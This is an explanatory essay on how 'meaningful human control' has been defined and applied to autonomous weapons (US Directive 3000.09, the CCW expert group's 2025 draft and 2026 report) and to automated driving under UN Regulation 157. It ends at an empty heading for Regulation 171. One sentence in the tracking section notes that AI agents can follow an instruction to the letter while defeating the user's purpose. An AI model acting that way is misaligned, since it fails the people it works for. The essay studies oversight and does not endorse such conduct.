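# Meaningful human control in weapons, vehicles and workplaces: how the requirement has been put into practice

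## What is meaningful human control, and where does the idea come from?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have real control over what an automated system does. The phrase comes from the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Researchers later applied it to automated driving. Labour and data-protection law developed a similar requirement, in different terms, for software that assigns, rates, disciplines or dismisses workers. The shared concern is that a person can be present, and even have the formal power to decide, yet have almost no effect on what happens.

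Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a moving vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone asks its operators to authorise a strike. They are still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone has received no answer and fires, killing six noncombatants.

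A driver whose car handles the whole trip on an ordinary day may have let their attention drift by the time an alarm sounds, a moment before the car reaches an obstacle its software cannot deal with. A manager might have to decide whether to dismiss a worker whom software has rated and proposed for termination. The screen shows a name, a score and a button marked "confirm", and thirty more files are waiting.

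Each of these systems has a human in it, but a human's presence isn't enough for real control. More time would help the operator and the driver. It would help the manager less, who could study the score for an hour without learning where it came from. Real control therefore probably depends on more than one condition.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy, which seemed inconsistent. A defence minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but the Ministry of Defence had written in its own doctrine note that it was a small technical step from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Both statements could hold because "human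 control" by itself rules out so little. Article 36 pointed out that some human will always set some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so it added the word "meaningful".

Article 36 asked for three things. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but human control is no longer meaningful once a weapon moves through several attacks that each require a new assessment of target and context.

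Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find earlier references to human control but credit Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the discussion. The group coined the phrase itself, as its managing partner, Richard Moyes, confirms in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). Heather Roff, a researcher who began working with Moyes on the concept in 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to a negotiating table. That purpose partly explains why the concept had so little content at first.

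Roff and Moyes (2016) then tried to specify what meaningful human control requires in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates at the UN's talks on conventional weapons. They start from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. From these premises they derive four elements.

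The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out what goals and reasoning led to an action. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will work. There must also be timely human action, a potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a system acts too fast for people to intervene, another system or process may do so instead.

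Roff and Moyes are stricter about who in the chain of command must exercise control. They require someone at the tactical level to make a legal judgment about each attack, so a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it. That judgment gets harder as the weapon becomes less predictable and operates over a wider area for longer.

Roff, looking back a decade after the phrase appeared, says meaningful human control never meant that a person must pull every trigger. Nobody has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after its release, and in her view human control over weapons has always consisted of processes, rules and delegated authority. Trabucco also takes a broad view, counting the developers who set the limits of a system's behaviour and the planners who decide whether to use it in a desert or a city. She criticises Article 36's original list on three grounds.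 The law of armed conflict already requires the information on the list, and requiring a human to pull the trigger gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She also argues that accountability comes only after the attack and so cannot affect how the system performs. This last objection is the weakest because, as Roff and Moyes had argued, people who expect to face consequences have a reason to act differently beforehand.

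Stretching the term this way has made it ambiguous. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that for some participants in the debate, meaningful control implies a hand on the trigger, while for others it extends back to an engineer who coded a targeting element during development. He also finds the phrase too passive, since a user can have all the machinery of control, including a kill switch, and never be obliged to use it. He proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful", so that the user has to be present, attentive and deliberating. His complaint about passivity is a good one, but his proposal is less convincing, because an investigator can check whether a switch worked far more easily than whether a user was paying attention.

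### Tracking and tracing

Engineers could not design systems to meet a phrase as loose as "meaningful human control", though diplomats could work with it for a while. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes a theory from the philosophy of free will, developed by Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe who cannot step outside to help someone in the street does not meet the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turns the two requirements into two conditions on the system and the people around it.

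The *tracking* condition says that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Their test for the factual half comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the proposition that children are present at a target, and M the system a commander uses to find out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, M would indicate that children are present;
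- if P were false, M would not indicate it.

Both halves of the condition concern how a system would behave in other situations, so a good record is not enough to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The moral half likewise requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons for acting changed.

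The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons a system must respond to. A car that will not exceed the speed limit when its driver is late can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of the public authority that made the traffic rules. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on the machine's behaviour. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes how the scale runs from a driver's proximal reasons to society's distal values and norms. A system can track reasons well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which can track proximal reasons flawlessly while failing to track distal ones. For example, an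 agent might carry out an instruction to the letter but defeat the purpose its user had in giving it.

*Tracing* requires that what an autonomous system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. Responsibility for a drunk-driving crash is traced in a similar way, because the driver may be in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

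A car can meet the tracking condition and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose its software tracks the relevant reasons well: it obeys traffic rules, yields to pedestrians and follows its driver's plans in a wide range of situations. Suppose also that responsibility is split as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe. The manufacturer knows the system's technical limits and how poorly people take back control, but has shifted responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts that responsibility but badly overestimates the car. Tracing fails because neither party both understands these limits and accepts responsibility, even though the car may go for years without an accident.

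A person can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who launches a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. The attack is a crime, but it meets both conditions for control because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is plainly culpable.

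### From philosophy to design

Engineers still could not tell from the theory what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that a design team could work on, and tried them out on an automated car and on software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with limits on where the system may work. Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is built to function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also include moral limits, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon, but that use is not part of its proper domain. Next, people and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's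 abilities. In hiring, that means agreeing on what "teamwork" or "creativity" refers to before a program scores anyone on it. In a car, it means at least that the driver and the software never both operate as though the other were in charge.

Their third property is the one that bears most directly on the operator, the driver and the manager. It sets an order among three quantities:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

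People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes having enough time to act, so a driver whose car alerts them only at the last second still has authority but is no longer able to use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same problem when a manager has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) describe the general problem in terms of human attention, saying that a rule can nominally give someone control while requiring more than human cognition can deliver.

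Finally, there should be explicit links between what the software does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important choice about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, which in practice means logging those decisions.

On this account, the four properties are necessary but not sufficient. They also come in degrees, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, still reported a lack of methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between a driver and an automated car supports meaningful control. Engineers have built human reasons into driving systems made of separate modules, but *CARE Drive* (2026)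 notes that those approaches depend on seeing the intermediate steps of a decision, and newer models that go straight from camera image to action do not expose these steps.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is more common in some fields than in others. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that it had figured almost exclusively in the political argument over weapons, and they used cars as a first trial outside it. According to Calvert, driving has since become perhaps the most active field for the concept after weapons. The question has barely arisen in surgery, because most surgical robots follow the surgeon's hands. Philosophers and engineers have applied the concept to hiring software, but the legal rules that protect workers grew out of concerns about data protection and fair treatment at work, not out of the weapons debate. Those rules use the terms "meaningful human intervention"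 and "human oversight".

### Four criteria, and the loop

The lists use different vocabularies but overlap a good deal. Four criteria cover most of their requirements for the human's position. Each can be phrased as a question about the overseer, the person assigned to supervise the system, whether a commander, a driver or a manager.

| Criterion | Question | Article 36 | Roff and Moyes | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |
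|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Is there enough time to act? | Timely consideration of each attack | Timely human action | Time, as part of ability |
| Understanding | Does the overseer know enough to judge? | Information on target, mission and effects | Accurate information; transparent technology | Compatible pictures of task and system |
| Veto | Can the overseer stop or change the outcome? | Positive action to start an attack | Potential for timely intervention | Authority backed by ability |
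| Traceability | Can some person rightly answer for it? | Accountability for outcomes | Accountability to a certain standard | Links between human decisions and system actions |

Tracking is not in the table because it is mostly a requirement on the machine, but the worse a system tracks human reasons, the more mistakes its overseer has to catch. Traceability differs from the other criteria because the person who answers for an outcome need not be the overseer. When nobody qualifies as that person, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

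An older way of describing the human's position refers to a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the system waits for their approval before it acts, and *on the loop* if it acts unless someone stops it. Usage varies slightly between fields. For cars, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines the human in the loop as the one driving, and the human on the loop as a safety driver who watches the system drive and can take over at any time.

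Roff considers the image of the loop unhelpful, and it does leave out a lot. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that putting a person in or on the loop does not make that person effective, especially when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. The image also describes a person's role at the start of a decision, and that role can change before the end. Trabucco's drone asks for permission to fire, which looks like a human in the loop. If no answer comes, it fires, so the operator's silence has the same effect as consent. In those last seconds the operator is on the loop at best, with a veto that must arrive before the drone's deadline.

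## What do military rules ask of the people who use autonomous weapons?

The US Department of Defense issued the first version of its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, a few months before Article 36 began campaigning for meaningful human control. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number on 25 January 2023, and sets out how the US armed forces are to design, test, approve and use such weapons. No treaty sets such rules for other countries. The closest attempt so far is a non-binding set of elements for a possible international instrument, which a UN expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026.

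The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the UN group's draft of December 2025 uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither document uses the term "meaningful human control". Both phrases leave open how much judgment or control is needed, so the more specific rules around them set most of the requirements.

### The American directive

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary defines "operator" and "fielding" but not this phrase. Because the rule is about design, it ensures only that people are able to exercise judgment. A separate rule covers whether a commander does so in a particular attack. It requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and within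 the law of war.

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are formally a subset of this class.

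A semi-autonomous weapon may, without its operator, find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A missile that locks on after launch also qualifies, provided its users' tactics make it as likely as possible that its seeker will find only the targets they chose. The term "specific group" limits this category, because it covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley is therefore autonomous, although a human chose both the model and the valley. Trabucco's drone would also count as autonomous.

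The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't apply to planning software that is separate from any weapon, even if an officer relies heavily on its output.

The directive requires the weapon to complete an engagement within the period, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or go back to the operator for more input. In practice, this moves much of the judgment earlier, to when someone sets the limits. The directive sets no minimum time for a human to think. It also has no rule about an operator's silence, so it wouldn't settle Trabucco's case.

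The rules on what people must understand about the weapon are much more detailed. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and show the system's status. The military services must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do and how to use it. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders know the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt, look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, and check after any changes that critical safety features still work.

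The technology and its data sources must also be transparent, auditable and explainable, but only to "relevant personnel", who need not be the people operating the weapon. An operator may know from training that a system is unreliable in heavy rain, while only the engineers know why. That knowledge is probably enough to decide whether to launch, but it helps less in judging a single target. The directive doesn't require an explanation of each choice as the weapon makes it.

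Only the operator-supervised class is defined as giving a human a veto. But every weapon under the directive needs clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate its functions, and the department's principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Even a fully autonomous weapon therefore needs some way to be switched off, though nobody has to watch it closely enough to do so.

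For traceability, the directive keeps responsibility with the department's personnel and calls for auditable methods and documentation. It doesn't expressly require a record of how the weapon chose each target. A US Senate committee's 2026 bill is more specific, with provisions on supervision, termination, monitoring data and records of target selection.

### Who approves the weapon, and who can skip the approval

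An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

At the earlier review, reviewers examine the design and plans to verify, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the review before fielding, they require demonstrated results, including evidence that the military can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions,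 environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. This exemption is reasonable in one respect, because an incoming missile is seldom a civilian object. But the directive describes the attacks as "time-critical or saturation attacks", so the supervisors of these weapons also have the least time to intervene. Air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft under that kind of pressure.

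The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, if any one of the four reviewing officials requests it. Senior officials outside the service that wants the weapon then no longer have to verify that people can, in practice, exercise the judgment the directive's main rule requires. The weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed.

### The UN draft of December 2025

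The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can remove a clause that most others want.

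The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), says that human judgement and control "is needed" for these weapons to comply with international law. It lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure this judgement and control.

States should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations and duly considers ethics. This requirement mostly serves traceability, but the human also needs to understand the weapon's likely effects to make the assessment.

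Under the draft, states should also ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control those effects, by restricting the weapon's types of target, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it can undertake by itself. These limits help users understand what the weapon might do, because a weapon that operates for an hour over empty sea can surprise its users in fewer ways than one that operates for a week over a city. The limit on engagements also determines how often the weapon needs fresh authorisation, and a limit of one attack per authorisation comes close to guaranteeing the attack-by-attack assessment that Article 36 wanted. The draft doesn't give a figure for any of these limits.

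Under the draft, the system also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning that continues during the mission. This keeps the machine from revising the human's decision, so it belongs in the same category as the veto. The word "significantly" leaves some room for small adjustments.

Under the rule on deactivation, states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The rule therefore doesn't require that a person be able to stop the weapon. A timer that shuts the weapon down after two hours would limit the harm and satisfy the second option, even if nobody could stop the weapon during those two hours.

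Finally, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The draft also covers realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces, incident investigations, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. It states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft is more specific than the American directive about the limits on a mission but much less specific about who tests and approves the weapon, so a country could adopt every measure in it without having any procedure like the Pentagon's double review.

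### From the draft to the consensus report

The text changed several times before the group adopted it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text on 5 June 2026, a draft final report on 7 July, further suggestions from the chair and a revised draft on 3 September. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September. That evening the chair proposed stopping the clock so that work could continue, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

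Paragraph 25 sets out what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the final wording in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under that wording, the components only have to be "operating together", and the system must be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

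According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stated for the record, hours before adoption, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose. On that reading, the mention of loss of life does not let a manufacturer escape the rules by calling its product an anti-drone weapon.

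Sari thinks the looser wording may cover a lot of equipment. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that finds the target can change from one strike to the next. Equipment that isn't a weapon might then count as part of one, and might need a legal review, because it could feed data into an attack. He isn't sure the group intended this.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the paragraph means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The characterisation appears to exclude a weapon sent against that formation, but it covers one that picks its own targets from a general class. The American directive draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

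#### Control and human judgment

Paragraph 36 contains the requirement of human control, and its word order was among the most disputed points of the last session. The drafts had "human judgment and control". The chair proposed "control and human judgment", and Turkey's statement shortly before adoption refers to the text in that form.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, explains the distinction between judgment and control with definitions that Pakistan had proposed a year earlier. Judgment covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. Judgment depends on understanding, one of the four criteria, and control is close to another, the veto. Portugal and Pakistan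 worried that if the word "human" applied only to judgment, a machine could exercise the control.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, records arguments for the change. Israel argued that people could read "human judgment and control" as a demand for ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Britain held that human mechanisms are only one part of a set of controls, and that human judgment is the legally essential part. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation, citing air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person could hardly intervene meaningfully.

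Singapore's example is a good reason not to require a human veto at every moment, but a weaker one for taking "human" away from "control" in every other case. A weapon that loiters over an area for six hours, for example, gives its supervisors plenty of time to intervene. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text then under discussion made clear that humans exercise control.

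#### The measures that disappeared

The list of measures under paragraph 36 also became shorter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records that on 1 September the list still included limits on the number of engagements. The chair's suggestions during the session omitted them. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for them to be restored, and the ICRC argued that they gave concrete guidance about the scale of an operation. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June draft and found that the limits had been removed. Without them, one authorisation can cover any number of attacks as long as the weapon meets its other limits.

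It is less clear whether the rule on mission parameters was deleted. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, but Turkey told the meeting that it understood paragraph 36(d) to still permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised. This suggests that some version of the rule survived, perhaps a softer one.

By July the draft also called, in paragraph 39(c), for these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in operation. The final report uses none of the four terms. Russia, India and Israel had objected that words such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied with definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Turkey called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that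 learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements.

The objection about vagueness isn't very strong. The American directive already requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the Nottingham definition of traceability is concrete enough for an engineer to build a logging system from. Removing the term doesn't remove anyone's responsibility, but an investigator without a record of what the weapon detected will find it harder to work out whose decision went wrong.

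The June draft had also banned the use of these weapons where their effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the available information, but doesn't require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and only reflected existing duties. According to Hankyoreh 21, the final report omits the clause, along with a rule against making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law and a rule on reviewing existing weapons after significant changes. The American directive, by contrast, requires new tests and reviews for modified systems.

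Human Rights Watch also says the text has lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It says the text previously covered all international law and now covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict.

The chair presented the report a week later, in the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and listed what remained: the requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

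| Criterion | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 | UN consensus report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops, or asks | Limits on duration and number of engagements | No limit on the number of engagements |
| Understanding | Clear interface, certified training, realistic testing | Effects that users can anticipate; testing and training | Use and anticipated effects must be understandable; no mention of predictability or explainability |
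| Veto | Power to end an engagement, for supervised weapons; deactivation procedures for all | Timely deactivation or self-neutralisation; no significant change of mission without a human | "Human" now attached to judgment; accounts differ on changes of mission |
| Traceability | Responsible personnel and auditable technology | Responsible chain of command; investigation of incidents | Accountability provisions kept; no mention of traceability |

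### New rules or existing law?

Governments that oppose a treaty don't generally argue against human control. Russia told the same preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of complying with the law. But it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. If each state decides what control consists of, though, other states have almost nothing to check.

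Turkey joined the consensus but stated conditions for the record. It holds that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" doesn't mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Jurist reports that the United States favours voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

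The ICRC's position on constant control is fairly close to that of these governments. It told the experts that humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The larger disagreement is over whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC regards them all as a minimum, even if the details vary from case to case. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations, and that states did not have to apply all of them but should choose among them according to context. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

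The ICRC also wants two rules that neither the directive nor the consensus report contains. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes one of them, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might use these weapons and armed groups might acquire them. Human Rights Watch supports the ban but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

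The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a weapon programmed then may not detect when it becomes a protected object again. A tank is much less likely to change its status, so the restriction would reduce the number of judgments that a human has to get right in advance. This matters most for a weapon that nobody can supervise closely.

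The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that existing law already requires an attacker to verify the specific object under attack, as well as establishing that its category is military. Mobile rocket launchers may be military by nature, but the attacker would still have to check whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If this reading is right, the governments that consider existing law sufficient have accepted a fairly demanding standard, and they would still need to explain how a person who approves only a category, an area and a time limit has met it.

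### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Support for negotiations grew while the text weakened. In September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the report was well below its expectations, after a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the report to be the basis for a negotiating mandate, and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

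The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without that mandate. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked it under the consensus rule. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The parties will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group finishes it.

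## What do driving rules ask of the person in or behind an automated vehicle?

Governments still disagree about whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding, but carmakers have faced binding rules on automated driving since January 2021. Most of these rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under a 1958 treaty, a country that applies one of the forum's regulations accepts vehicles that another participating country has approved under it. The regulations bind manufacturers, not drivers, but they shape the driver's job by specifying what the car must display, how long it must wait for the driver to respond and what it must do if the driver doesn't.

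### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

Regulators and engineers usually describe automated driving with J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. Its six levels differ in how the driver and the system divide three jobs.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
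| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in some conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Levels 2 and 3 give the person nearly opposite duties, though they can feel the same from the driver's seat because the car steers, accelerates and brakes in both. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly and correct the car without waiting for an alarm. At level 3 the person may stop watching but has to take over when the car signals them to. If the driver reads email at level 2, nobody is watching the road, while allowing that kind of activity is roughly the purpose of a level 3 system, if national law permits it.

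According to Bocharov (2021), a level 2 system can be so poor that the driver keeps having to prevent a disaster, or so good that the driver stops supervising it. Fixing the first problem may therefore create the second. Calvert labels level 3 "supervised autonomy", but the name suits level 2 better, since a level 3 system has to work for someone who isn't supervising it.

Systems at levels 3 and 4 drive only within their operational design domain, which might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. When a level 3 car is about to leave that domain, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the person take over. If nobody does, the car brings itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. A level 4 car has to reach that state without relying on anyone.

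### Regulation 157: a driver who may look away

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which work at level 3. Its first version limited them to a maximum speed of 60 km/h and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

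The system switches on only if the driver deliberately activates it, is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over. Its self-check must also detect no faults, and its data recorder must be working.

While it drives, the car keeps checking that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls, must have confirmed this within the last thirty seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within fifteen seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks show that the driver is awake and present, but not that the driver knows what is happening on the road, which they don't need to show at level 3.

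If the car can predict the event that requires a driver, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue a transition demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody takes over. If the event is unexpected, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, but it must make the demand more insistent within four seconds and shut off any entertainment on its own screens.

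If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before doing this, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The rule sets only how long the car must keep driving itself, though the ten seconds are often described as the time a driver needs. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites work that puts takeover times at two to twenty-six seconds, so some drivers will still be getting ready when the car starts to brake.

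For those drivers, the regulation provides a safe default, meaning an acceptable outcome when no human responds. A car under Regulation 157 slows down, whereas Trabucco's drone fires if its operators stay silent. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, but less so than driving on unsupervised.

If a collision is imminent, the regulation also requires the system itself to brake or swerve, rather than relying on the driver.

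The driver can override the system by steering, or by braking harder than the car is braking. The steering input has to pass a threshold, so that an accidental nudge doesn't count. However, the car may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This makes sense for a driver who wakes in a panic and jerks the wheel towards a lorry, but it also means that the driver's ability to override the system depends on the car assessing the situation correctly.

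The car must record when the system was switched on and off, each transition demand and the reason for it, emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures, and any driver input that the system suppressed. Each entry includes the time and the software version. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with six months of use. An investigator can use the entries to establish whether the person or the system was driving when a crash happened, but not what the cameras detected. Liability depends on national law, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

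### Regulation 171: a driver who must keep watching

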